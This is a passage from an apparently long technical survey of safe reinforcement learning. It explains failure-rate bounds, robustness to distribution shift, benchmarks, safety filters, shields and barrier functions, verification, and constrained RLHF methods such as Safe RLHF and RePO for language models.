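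- Its average loss is at most $\epsilon$ worse than that of the best model that meets the constraints.
- It exceeds each limit on an average by at most $\epsilon$.
- It meets each pointwise limit everywhere except on a set of data with probability at most $\epsilon$.

The last condition turns a requirement for every point into a chance constraint, which puts no limit on the size of the violations.

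Chamon and Ribeiro prove that constraints make learning no harder in terms of data. Up to a constant factor, the number of samples needed is

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $d$ is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how many different patterns the models can fit. With $d = 1{,}000$, $\epsilon = 1\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the formula gives about ten million samples. Yet 300 clean runs on fresh data are enough to show that a finished model fails at most 1% of the time. The difference arises because training selects a model using the same data that the guarantee relies on, so the guarantee has to cover every model that training might have selected.

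The theorem concerns supervised learning, where the data come from fixed distributions. A policy affects which states it visits, so a state that was rare in the training data may become common once the policy changes.

Boero and colleagues criticize the definition for setting no lower limit on the loss, since a model that meets the constraints only at the sampled points may achieve a lower loss than any model that meets them everywhere. They instead require the loss to be no more than $\epsilon$ above or below the true constrained optimum. Under this requirement, no convergence rate holds for every distribution.

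The analysis assigns each data point a multiplier, equal to the influence of its constraint on the best achievable loss divided by the point's probability. If fast starts are 1% of the data and have a total influence of 0.5, their multiplier is 50. The error bound contains the largest multiplier times a term that typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of samples. If the largest multiplier is 50 times as large, keeping that part of the bound the same therefore requires about 2,500 times as much data. Capping the multipliers restores a guarantee but allows violations at a fixed penalty rate. Those violations would occur at the points with the largest multipliers, here the fast starts.

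### From a tested policy to a new one

Every change to a policy normally requires a new set of tests. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, instead bound the new policy's failure probability using tests of the old one. The new policy may make any action at most $\alpha$ times as likely as the old policy did, in every state:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s) \le \alpha\,\pi_{\text{base}}(a|s).$$

The start and the environment's responses have the same probabilities under both policies, so a run with $T$ actions becomes at most $\alpha^T$ times as likely. Adding up all the runs that fail gives

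$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \le \epsilon_{\text{base}}\,\alpha^T.$$

CPO's trust region limits the change in the policy only on average, whereas SPoRt's limit on the ratio of the new policy's action probabilities to the base policy's holds in rare states too. To enforce this limit, SPoRt replaces the new policy's action distribution at each step with the closest one that satisfies it. The base policy's actions must be fairly random, since the replacement must be less random than the base.

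Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. They ran the base policy about 10,000 times and bounded its failure probability at 0.9%. They then trained faster policies for runs of up to 21 steps and tested each setting in 1,000 runs.

| Maximum ratio $\alpha$ | Theoretical bound on failures | Upper bound from 1,000 test runs |
|---|---|---|
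| 1 (base policy) | 0.9% | about 2.5% |
| 1.12 | 10% | about 2.5% |
| 1.25 | about 100% | about 2.5% |
| 100, trained with the ratio limit | no useful bound | about 2.5% |

The last column gives upper bounds on the failure rate, not observed rates. At $\alpha = 1$ both bounds describe the same policy, and the one from the test runs is higher because it relies on a tenth as many runs. The 0.9% bound has a confidence level of $1 - 10^{-7}$, so it corresponds to roughly 45 failures in 10,000 runs. If the later tests used the same confidence level, a bound of 2.5% corresponds to three or four failures in 1,000 runs. The observed failure rate would then be about 0.4% throughout, far below the theoretical bound for the new policies.

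The bound allows little change to the policy, and even less for longer runs. At $\alpha = 1.12$, the guarantee is about ten times weaker than for the base policy, and the robot reaches the goal only 2% sooner. Keeping the guarantee within a factor of two of the base policy's requires $\alpha \le 1.034$ for 21 steps and $\alpha \le 1.0007$ for 1,000 steps.

Cloete and colleagues instead took a policy trained without regard for the hazard and applied the ratio limit afterwards. Failures rose sharply at high values of $\alpha$, and at $\alpha = 100$ the robot's average path crossed the hazard. The low failure rate in the last row of the table therefore depends on how the policy was trained, not only on the ratio.

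### When conditions differ from training

All the sampling bounds above assume that the test runs come from the same distribution as real use. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens when this assumption fails. They used eight safe training methods to produce policies that control blood glucose in simulated diabetes patients. They trained each policy on a single patient from one age group and diabetes type, then tested it on nine unseen patients whose bodies respond differently to insulin.

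The table shows five of the methods. Each policy was meant to keep glucose in the target range more than 80% of the time and to keep the clinical risk index below 5.

| Method | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
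| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight methods met both targets on the training patients, but all seven missed both on the unseen ones. Their time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points. Under CPO, for example, time outside the target range rose from 12.7% to 23.3%. PCPO, the eighth method, did not get worse, but it had already performed poorly in training.

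Training on a single patient makes the test severe, and more varied training patients might have reduced the drop. Kwon and colleagues also used one-day runs in training and seven-day runs in evaluation. Unless they also tested the training patients over seven days, part of the drop could come from the longer runs. Their figures are averages, so the worst patient may have fared much worse.

In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on planning in small grid worlds, an agent trains with a gate open and is then tested with the gate closed for the first few steps. Because the agent trains in only one version of the world, even freeing a single cell counts as a major distribution shift in these tests.

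Conditions may also change while the policy is running. Suppose the road suddenly becomes wet in 1% of a car's runs, and the car crashes in 20% of those runs and 0.1% of the others. Its overall crash rate is only 0.3%, so the crash rate for the wet-road runs needs to be reported separately. For this reason, Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, counts violations in short windows after each change. The experiments use a simulated motorway merge where the traffic conditions change with probability one half at every step. Real traffic rarely changes that fast, so the results are weak evidence of how well a policy recovers from a single lasting change.

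If the violation probability also varies smoothly with the conditions, changing by at most $L$ per unit, then a probability of at most $\alpha$ becomes at most $\alpha + L\delta$ after a change of size $\delta$. With $\alpha = 1\%$ and $L = 0.2$ per m/s² of lost braking, the probability could be as high as 51% on a wet road that reduces braking by 2.5 m/s². The bound is useful only for small changes or for policies that are insensitive to the conditions.

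### How much the random seed matters

A number called the seed determines the random initial network parameters and the random runs used in training. Training with the same algorithm but different seeds can produce very different policies. Tomilin and colleagues trained each of their methods with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the average final score was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On the hardest tasks it was still about ±30% with 20 seeds, because training sometimes failed altogether. On two tasks, the interval was misleadingly narrow with three seeds, narrower than with 20, because the first three happened to give similar scores.

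A narrow confidence interval for the mean violation rate doesn't rule out that some seeds produce unsafe policies. If one seed in ten does, there is a 59% chance that a sample of five seeds includes none of them. Even if 20 seeds all produce safe policies, the 95% upper bound on the share of unsafe ones is 14%. A report should therefore give the worst seed's violation rate beside the mean. For example, if three seeds have violation rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 9%, the mean is 3.1%, which is far from the rate of any of the three policies.

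Comparing policies trained with different random seeds shows how reliable the training method is. Someone who plans to deploy one particular policy still has to test that policy, however well the policies from other seeds did.

### A test procedure

For the car, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the policy, the definition of a failure and the number of test runs in advance.
2. Search for failures over starting states, sensor errors and braking strengths. Use several search methods with random restarts, including some that played no part in training, since the policy has already adapted to its training adversaries.
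3. Draw fresh starting states from the distribution expected in use, and report the number of failures with its 95% upper bound.
4. Run extra tests from fast or close starts, and use importance sampling to combine them with the others.
5. Repeat the tests on wet roads, with worn brakes and for longer drives, and report each condition separately.
6. Train again with several seeds, and report the worst policy beside the average.

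The tester runs the search first because a single failure, which may take little effort to find, can show that the policy is unsafe before the tester uses up the fresh starting states. For each failure, the tester should also check whether the starting state was in the largest feasible set, because no policy could have avoided a failure from a state outside it.

### What Safety-Gymnasium measures and omits

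Many experiments in the earlier sections used *Safety-Gymnasium*. Its robots move through spaces containing hazard zones, pillars, fragile vases and moving objects, or run under a speed limit. It also includes tasks with camera images, several agents and robotic hands. The main safety score is the average cost per episode divided by a limit of 25, and a policy complies if its score is at most 1.

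This score suits the ordinary CMDP, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* notes that the benchmark is built around limits on cumulative cost. Because the score is an average, it can hide rare bad episodes. PPO-Lagrangian's score of 0.39 on CarGoal means an average cost of almost 10 per episode, which could come from small violations in every episode or large ones in a few.

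Whether a policy counts as safe also depends on the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied a limit of 20 to every task. On the Push and Button tasks, returns fell to nearly zero for all the methods, so the comparison could not separate good methods from bad ones. Researchers therefore often set a different limit for each task, so "safe" means different things on different tasks.

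Implementation details can matter as much as the choice of method. In the benchmark's results, three implementations of TRPO-Lagrangian had costs of 2.38, 0.01 and 0.79 times the limit on the humanoid speed task. The benchmark paper states that all the safe methods stayed within the limit on speed tasks, but the 2.38 contradicts this. In CRAX, which adapts several of the benchmark's tasks, changing one general PPO setting raised the reward of three methods on a pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake a method that had been ahead of them.

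The standard scores are also computed without changing the dynamics or searching for the worst case. According to its paper, the benchmark doesn't cover every kind of constraint, and its results may not transfer to real applications. CRAX keeps the average-cost criterion and evaluates each final policy in 128 episodes. Even if all 128 were free of violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 2.3%.

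*SB-TRPO* (2025) gets more information from the same tasks by setting the cost limit to zero and reporting the probability of a safe episode alongside the average cost. It marks results where this probability is below 50%, so an unmarked policy can still violate the constraint in up to half its episodes.

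## Adding safeguards outside the gradient

A penalty influences the policy only during training. Afterwards, nothing checks the policy's actions. If a driving policy outputs weak braking in a state that training rarely reached, the car brakes weakly. Guaranteeing that each action is safe requires a component outside the policy that can override it.

### A filter for the braking car

A *safety filter* predicts the effect of each proposed action before the car carries it out. The filter can use the largest feasible set, $d \ge v^2/10$. If the action would keep the car in this set after the next 0.1-second step, the filter allows it. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest braking strength that keeps the car in the set, an operation called *projection*.

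Suppose the car is 12 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s. Full braking takes 10 m, so the car has 2 m to spare, which it covers in 0.2 seconds. The filter therefore lets the policy coast for two steps and then forces full braking, which stops the car right at the obstacle. If the car coasted for one more step, it would hit the obstacle at 3.2 m/s.

If the car starts inside the set and moves as the filter predicts, it never crashes, even if the policy is an untrained network. But on a wet road with a maximum braking of 2.5 m/s², the same filter still starts braking only 10 m from the obstacle, and the car hits it at 7.1 m/s. If instead the sensor reads 3 m too long, full braking starts at a true distance of 7 m and the impact speed is 5.5 m/s. A filter designed for the wet road would use the set $d \ge v^2/5$. A car at 12 m and 10 m/s is already outside that set, so no filter can guarantee its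 safety.

The car's feasible set has a simple formula, but for most systems the set is harder to compute. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) write in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that the standard numerical method doesn't scale beyond six continuous state variables. They instead trained a fallback policy and a network that predicts which states are safe, and built two filters for a simulated car in *Safety-Gymnasium*. One filter relies on the network's prediction. The other simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the simulated car comes safely to a stop.

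On two tasks with five seeds each, the simulating filter had no violations during training. The network-based filter had some, though fewer than CPO or ordinary SAC. The simulating filter needs an accurate simulator and a known safe state, such as standing still, which an aircraft in flight lacks.

### Shields from formal rules

A *shield* also blocks unsafe actions, but it starts from a formal rule. Typically, a program searches a finite, simplified model of the environment for actions that leave the agent able to keep the rule. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) handles continuous states by working backwards from the rule to its *weakest precondition*, the least restrictive condition that, if met now, guarantees the rule will hold later.

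Their example is a car with a speed limit of 1. Each step adds 0.1 times the acceleration to the speed, plus an unknown disturbance of at most 0.01. The car is travelling at 0.9, and the rule must hold for two steps. With the worst disturbances, the two accelerations $a_0$ and $a_1$ must satisfy

$$0.91 + 0.1a_0 \le 1, \qquad 0.92 + 0.1a_0 + 0.1a_1 \le 1.$$

If the policy proposes $a_0 = 1$, the shield reduces it to 0.8. This assumes the car can't brake. If it could brake slightly at the second step, $a_0 = 0.9$ would also be safe.

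A shield that looks only a few steps ahead can intervene too late. With a five-step horizon, a shield for the braking car would let it coast at 10 m/s until it was less than 5 m from the obstacle. By then, even full braking would lead to a crash at about 7 m/s.

### Control barrier functions

A filter that intervenes at the last moment brakes abruptly and uses up the whole margin. A *control barrier function* limits how fast the margin may shrink. It is a function $B(s)$ that is zero or negative in a chosen set of safe states and positive outside it. In every state of the set, some action must lead to a next state $s'$ with

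$$B(s') \le (1-\alpha)\,B(s), \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

The margin $-B$ can then lose at most a share $\alpha$ of its size per step, so it never becomes negative. (Safe gradient flow applies the same idea to expected cost during training.)

For the car, $B = v^2/10 - d$ works because full braking keeps $B$ constant. At $d = 12$ m and $v = 10$ m/s, the margin $-B$ is 2 m, and with $\alpha = 0.3$ at least 1.4 m must remain after the next step. Coasting would leave only 1 m, so the filter requires some braking. The table shows the weakest braking each filter allows at 10 m/s.

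| Distance to the obstacle | Feasible-set filter | Barrier filter, $\alpha = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 13 m | 0 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |
| 12 m | 0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| 11 m | 0 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| 10.5 m | 2.5 m/s² | 4.2 m/s² |
| 10 m | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |

The more obvious choice, $B = -d$, is not a barrier function, because it is negative even when the car is 0.5 m from the obstacle and approaching it at 10 m/s, when no action can prevent a crash.

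Finding a valid barrier function is hard for complicated systems. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) proves that the safety value described earlier, the largest $h$ on the path ahead, is always a barrier function when the dynamics and the policy are deterministic. Following the policy never raises this value, so the condition holds wherever the value is zero or negative. A critic can therefore learn a barrier function from runs of the policy. However, a poor policy gives a needlessly small safe set. For the policy that always brakes at 4 m/s², the safety value at 12 m and 10 m/s is +0.5, although full braking would still stop the car in time.

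DGPPO trains groups of robots that each observe only their surroundings. Its barrier function is a graph neural network, which can handle a changing number of neighbours. DGPPO checks the barrier condition on sampled steps, because the dynamics are unknown and a filter can't calculate the next state. The update improves task performance where the condition holds and reduces the violation where it fails.

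On seven simulated tasks with three robots each, DGPPO kept nearly all the robots safe throughout, using the same settings for every task. Methods with penalties or multipliers tended to achieve either safety or performance, depending on their settings. On one task, replacing the learned barrier with the raw constraint lowered the safety rate by about 15%.

These results don't guarantee safety. Each trained policy ran from 32 starting conditions, and even 32 runs without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of 8.9% on the failure rate. DGPPO uses the barrier condition only as a training target, so nothing checks the robots' actions after training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that safety requires the condition to hold in every state, which is hard to achieve by learning.

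### How a filter changes learning

Adding a filter after training can make a policy perform badly. For example, a car policy trained only for gentle braking never brakes. With the filter added, a car starting at 12 m and 10 m/s coasts for two steps and then brakes fully for 20 steps, for a total reward of −500. If the policy is trained with the filter, it can learn to brake at 4.2 m/s² from the start, which also stops the car in time and gives a total reward of −417.

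Oh and colleagues prove that training with a perfect filter does not reduce reward in the long run. A perfect filter changes only actions that could take the agent out of the largest feasible set, so every safe policy remains available, including the best one, which a stricter filter could exclude. The filter has to stay in place after training, because training does not teach the policy to avoid actions that the filter always corrects. In their experiments, the filtered policies earned at least as much reward as CPO and SAC.

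Projection can hide information from the policy, however. At 10.5 m and 10 m/s, the weakest safe braking is 2.5 m/s². Whether the policy proposes 0, 1 or 2 m/s², the car brakes at 2.5 and the outcome is the same. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. If $a$ is the proposed action and $a_s$ the one carried out, the chain rule gives

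$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial a_s}\,\frac{\partial a_s}{\partial a}, \qquad \frac{\partial a_s}{\partial a} = 0 \ \text{ for } a < 2.5.$$

The gradient at a proposal of 1 m/s² is zero, even if braking at 3 m/s² would be better. When an action has several components, the gradient is zero only in the direction of the projection.

A policy that varies its braking at random can still learn from the proposals above 2.5 m/s², but deterministic policies are more vulnerable. The trainer can either differentiate through the filter, which gives this zero gradient, or treat the filter as part of the environment and let a critic learn its effects. A perfect critic would be flat too, but a real critic's errors may leave a usable slope. Markgraf and colleagues compared the two approaches on balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, navigating around obstacles and managing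 a building's energy. Treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where it was slightly worse.

The usual remedy is to penalise the correction by $w\,(a - a_s)^2$. For a proposal of 1 m/s², the penalty is $2.25w$, and its slope pushes the proposal towards 2.5 m/s². With penalties in both approaches, the better version of differentiating through the filter matched or beat the alternative on all four tasks, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

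### Analytic gradients through safeguards

Aliasing is most harmful when training relies on simulator gradients. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) added safeguards to SHAC, an algorithm that differentiates through short stretches of simulation and uses a critic to estimate the rewards after each stretch. The paper compared projection with a *ray mask*, which moves actions towards the centre of the safe range.

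At 10.5 m, the car's safe range is 2.5 to 5 m/s², centred on 3.75. Below the centre, the mask divides a proposal's distance from the centre by three, so proposals of 0 and 1.5 m/s² become 2.5 and 3. The slope of the mask's output with respect to the proposal is therefore one third instead of zero. The drawback is that the mask also alters safe actions, turning a proposal of 3 into 3.5.

The three tasks were balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, and running a household's battery and heat pump cheaply while keeping the rooms comfortable. The table shows average returns over ten seeds, leaving out runs that failed to converge. Values closer to zero are better.

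| Algorithm | Safeguard | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC | none | −8 | −157 | −114,164 |
| SHAC | projection | −8 | −333 | −89,167 |
| SHAC | ray mask | −8 | −251 | −8,793 |
| PPO | none | −596 | −1,710 | −2,739 |
| PPO | projection | −10 | −402 | −2,293 |
| PPO | ray mask | −12 | −379 | −339,006 |
| SAC | none | −14 | −1,046 | −5,225 |
| SAC | projection | −1,083 | −338 | −150,179 |
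| SAC | ray mask | −424 | −377 | −1,843 |

With either safeguard, SHAC did best on the pendulum and the quadrotor, though with projection its lead on the quadrotor was tiny. It did worse on the energy task, which Walter and colleagues attribute to the randomness of that environment. Projection halted two of the ten SHAC runs on the pendulum, where the action is a single number, so projection removes the whole gradient. Penalizing the correction brought SHAC with projection back to about the level of training without a safeguard.

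In a timing test on the pendulum, training took about five times as long with projection and eight to ten times as long with the ray mask. The safety guarantee came from safe sets based on a model of each system, so better gradients improved only performance.

### Verifying the finished policy

A filter checks one state at a time while the car is running. *Formal verification* means trying to prove before deployment that the policy is safe when it starts from any state in a region. One approach is to calculate the range of actions the network can produce for a range of states, then the range of states that can follow, and to repeat this for each step.

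The calculated ranges can grow much wider than the true ones. Suppose a policy brakes at $v/2$, so that the speed falls by 5% per step, and the starting speed is between 9 and 10 m/s. After two seconds, the possible speeds differ by only 0.36 m/s. But a simple range calculation pairs the highest speed with the weakest braking, even though a faster car brakes harder. The calculated range therefore widens by 5% per step, to 2.7 m/s, and may include crashes that can't happen. Splitting the starting range into ten parts makes the error ten times smaller, but with many state variables the number of combinations of parts grows as fast as the test grid described earlier.

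When a verifier finds a real violation, it returns a *counterexample*, such as a starting state from which the car crashes. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) describes a training loop that collects counterexamples, retrains the policy until it handles them, and searches again. Adversarial training works similarly, but a verifier can also prove that no counterexamples remain. If the loop ends, the policy is safe, but it may never end because each repair can create a new failure.

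*VESPA* (2026) applies this idea to decision trees, which choose actions through a series of simple tests. On CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, the verifier could prove policies safe for an average of 63.8 steps before they trained on counterexamples and at least 92.7 afterwards. Two rounds with counterexamples achieved as much as ten rounds of the same loop without them. The proofs don't establish safety beyond the steps they cover.

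### Exploring safely with a learned model

When the dynamics are unknown in advance, the agent has to learn them without causing accidents. Anderson and colleagues' method, SPICE, learns a model from its runs, builds a shield from the model, and uses the shield to collect more data. If the model's error exceeds its assumed bound with probability $\delta$ at each step, the agent is safe after $i$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^i$. With $\delta = 1\%$, this lower bound is 67% after 40 steps. The first runs have no shield because there is no model yet.

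On ten simulated tasks, they report that SPICE had 89% fewer violations during training than CPO and 73% fewer than a shield based on a learned cost critic. These figures average the ratios for each task, so two tasks on which SPICE had almost no violations count heavily. Adding up the violations on all the tasks gives smaller reductions of 66% and 44%. The critic-based shield had fewer violations than SPICE on three tasks, possibly because a critic can predict dangers beyond SPICE's short horizon.

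*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires the policy to be safe under many plausible models at once. For example, if the car's maximum braking could be 4, 4.6 or 5.2 m/s², the policy has to leave 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s, which is the stopping distance at 4 m/s². As new data rule out the lower values, the policy can brake later. To keep the agent learning, the method also requires each policy to visit sufficiently uncertain states, and exploration stops when no safe policy can do so.

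The method provably keeps the expected cost within its limit in every training episode, with high probability. The proof requires an initial model with a known bound on its error, and a policy that is safe by some margin for every model within that bound. Individual runs can still crash, because the limit applies only to the expected cost.

The theory can also demand extreme precision. One of the sampled models must be within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics, and to allow for this error the method lowers the cost limit by

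$$\zeta\,\frac{\sqrt{n}\;T^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma},$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables, $T$ the number of steps, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step and $\sigma$ the size of the random noise. For a 40-step car run with two state variables, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, lowering the limit by only 0.01 requires $\zeta$ to be less than a millionth. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples are enough in practice than the theory requires.

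On two simulated balancing tasks, their method stayed within the limit throughout training, while a version that used only the average model did not. They also trained a real remote-controlled race car to drive around an obstacle, starting from recorded driving data. The car improved on its initial policy and stayed safe in all three training runs. For the car, they used an ensemble of neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover.

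### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending model-based guarantees to AI systems in general. Its framework has three parts: a *world model* that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a *safety specification* that defines acceptable effects, and a *verifier* that proves the specification holds in the world model or bounds the probability of a violation. For the car, the world model is the equations of motion, the specification is the rule $d \ge 0$, and the verifier's output is the proof that the filter keeps the car in the feasible set.

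The main objection is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can take the model's uncertainty into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.1\%$, this lower bound is only 37% after 1,000 steps. Someone also has to justify the value of $\epsilon$, which is difficult when the most serious errors may be ones nobody has thought of.

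They also argue that an AI that could carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. But people might not be able to understand or check such a model. Causing harm can also require less knowledge than ruling it out. For example, a driver can crash without knowing the road's friction, but a safety proof would depend on it.

Their strongest reply is that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Road tests, for example, assume that future roads will resemble the ones tested. Explicit assumptions are easier to challenge, but they can still be false, and real roads involve effects that no one thought to model.

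Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of it can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret, and suggest proving the system safe for every behaviour in a set of possible ones. This can make the system very cautious. If a pedestrian might step out 1 m ahead at any moment, the car can't drive faster than 3.2 m/s.

They expect progress in automated theorem proving to make verification easier, but easier verification would not correct an inaccurate world model or a poor specification. A rule such as $d \ge 0$ is easy to write down, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the recipient and the world they act in.

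## Applying constrained training to language models

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In the terms used earlier, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model, which gives a probability for every possible next token. The next state is the old text with the new token added, and a run is one complete response.

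The dynamics are therefore known exactly, and the difficulty is in defining the cost function. No formula determines whether a response is harmful, whereas a sensor can measure a car's distance to an obstacle. Trainers rely on a second model trained to score harm, so any constraint limits that score and only indirectly limits harm. Testing also covers very few of the possible prompts, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ prompts of just 20 tokens.

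### Separate scores for help and harm

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to earn a high reward. A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and safety, which can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for a crime are more helpful than a refusal, but also more harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore had people judge the two qualities separately, and trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm.

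For a prompt $x$, the cost model predicts that people will judge response $y$ more harmful than $y'$ with probability $\sigma(C(x,y) - C(x,y'))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Because this probability depends only on the difference between the costs, adding 5 to every cost would leave the predictions unchanged but change which responses meet a limit of zero. People therefore also labelled each response as harmful or harmless, and the cost model learned to give positive costs to harmful responses and negative costs to harmless ones.

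Dai and colleagues started by requiring that the cost $C(x,y)$ be at most 0 for every prompt $x$ and response $y$. This is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the mean cost instead and enforced the limit with a Lagrange multiplier.

They applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human raters, who also found the final model more helpful. Seven versions with a fixed weight on cost did not balance safety and helpfulness as well. From the second round on, however, researchers also attacked the model with prompts and added the successful ones to its training data, so part of the improvement may come from the new data.

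### How safe answers offset harmful ones

Suppose three policies each answer the same ten prompts.

| Policy | Costs of answers 1 to 7 | Costs of answers 8, 9 and 10 | Mean cost | Mean of the positive parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 each | 2, 6, 12 | −1.5 | 2.0 |
| B | −1 each | −1, −1, −1 | −1.0 | 0 |
| C | −8 each | 2, 6, 12 | −3.6 | 2.0 |

All three policies meet a limit of zero on the mean, but three of the ten answers from A and C are harmful. Ranked by the mean, B is the least safe, although it is the only policy with no harmful answers. In most of the earlier examples, costs were never negative, so a safe run added nothing to the total. Here costs can be negative, so a very cautious answer to one prompt can cancel out a harmful answer to another.

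Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In one experiment, they started with a model whose mean cost already met the limit, even though nearly half its responses were harmful. Training it further with a limit on the mean cost did not make it safer.

Their method, RePO, replaces each cost with its positive part, $\max(0, C)$, and penalises the mean of these values. In each batch, the update for harmless responses uses only helpfulness. For harmful responses, it weights helpfulness by $1/(1+\lambda)$ and cost by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 4$, policy A would train only for helpfulness on its first seven answers and put 80% of the weight on reducing harm in the other three. The penalty $\lambda$ can only rise, so RePO caps it.

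The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF on two models. The responses in the fourth column were evaluated with the same cost model used in training.

| Model | Training | Mean cost | Harmful according to the cost model | Harmful according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | before safety training | 6.2 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.9 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
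| Llama 3.2 3B | before safety training | 7.5 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.4 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

Safe RLHF's mean cost was far below zero on both models, yet many responses were harmful. RePO did better according to both the cost model and GPT-4. GPT-4 classified many more responses as harmful than the cost model did, but it evaluated responses to a different set of prompts, so the gap doesn't prove that training exploited the cost model.

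Peng and colleagues prove that their penalised problem is equivalent to requiring $C \le 0$ for every response, if $\lambda$ can grow without limit. But a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so if it samples from these probabilities, it could produce any harmful response. It therefore can't meet the strict requirement, and RePO can only make violations rarer and milder.

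### Confidence in the mean and limits on the tail

A model that meets its limit on the training prompts may exceed it on new ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test on prompts kept out of training. If the $m$ test responses have mean cost $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$, the method accepts the model only if

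$$\bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the limit and $t$ depends on the required confidence. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. To make passing more likely, training uses a stricter version of the limit.

The guarantee covers only the mean cost. If policy A answers 4,000 test prompts with the same mix of costs as in the table, the standard deviation is 5.8 and the 90% upper bound on the mean is −1.38. Policy A therefore passes the test for a limit of zero even though 30% of its answers are harmful.

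The choice of cost model weakens the guarantee further. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the labels that Safe RLHF used, so a cost of zero need not mark the boundary between harmless and harmful responses. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, which attackers will not do.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every accepted model met the limit. This gives a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, which is within the target of at most 10%. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 judged the method's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

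In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) instead limit the share of prompts on which a model gets worse. They study supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example responses. For each prompt in a safety set, $\Delta$ is the drop in the log-probability of a known safe response. They allow $\Delta$ to exceed 0.1 on at most 5% of the prompts. A drop of 0.1 makes the safe response about 10% less likely.

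To make this yes-or-no count differentiable, they replace it with $\max(0,\,1 + 10(\Delta - 0.1))$, which is at least 1 whenever the drop exceeds 0.1. This simplifies to $\max(0, 10\Delta)$, so the constraint becomes

$$\text{mean of } \max(0,\Delta) \le 0.005.$$

Setting $\eta = 0$ in the CVaR formula given earlier shows that the average drop over the worst 5% of prompts is then at most $0.005/0.05 = 0.1$. The constraint therefore also limits how large the drops are, and a drop of 1 on a single prompt out of 200 is enough to reach the limit. Updates follow the same rule as safe gradient flow.

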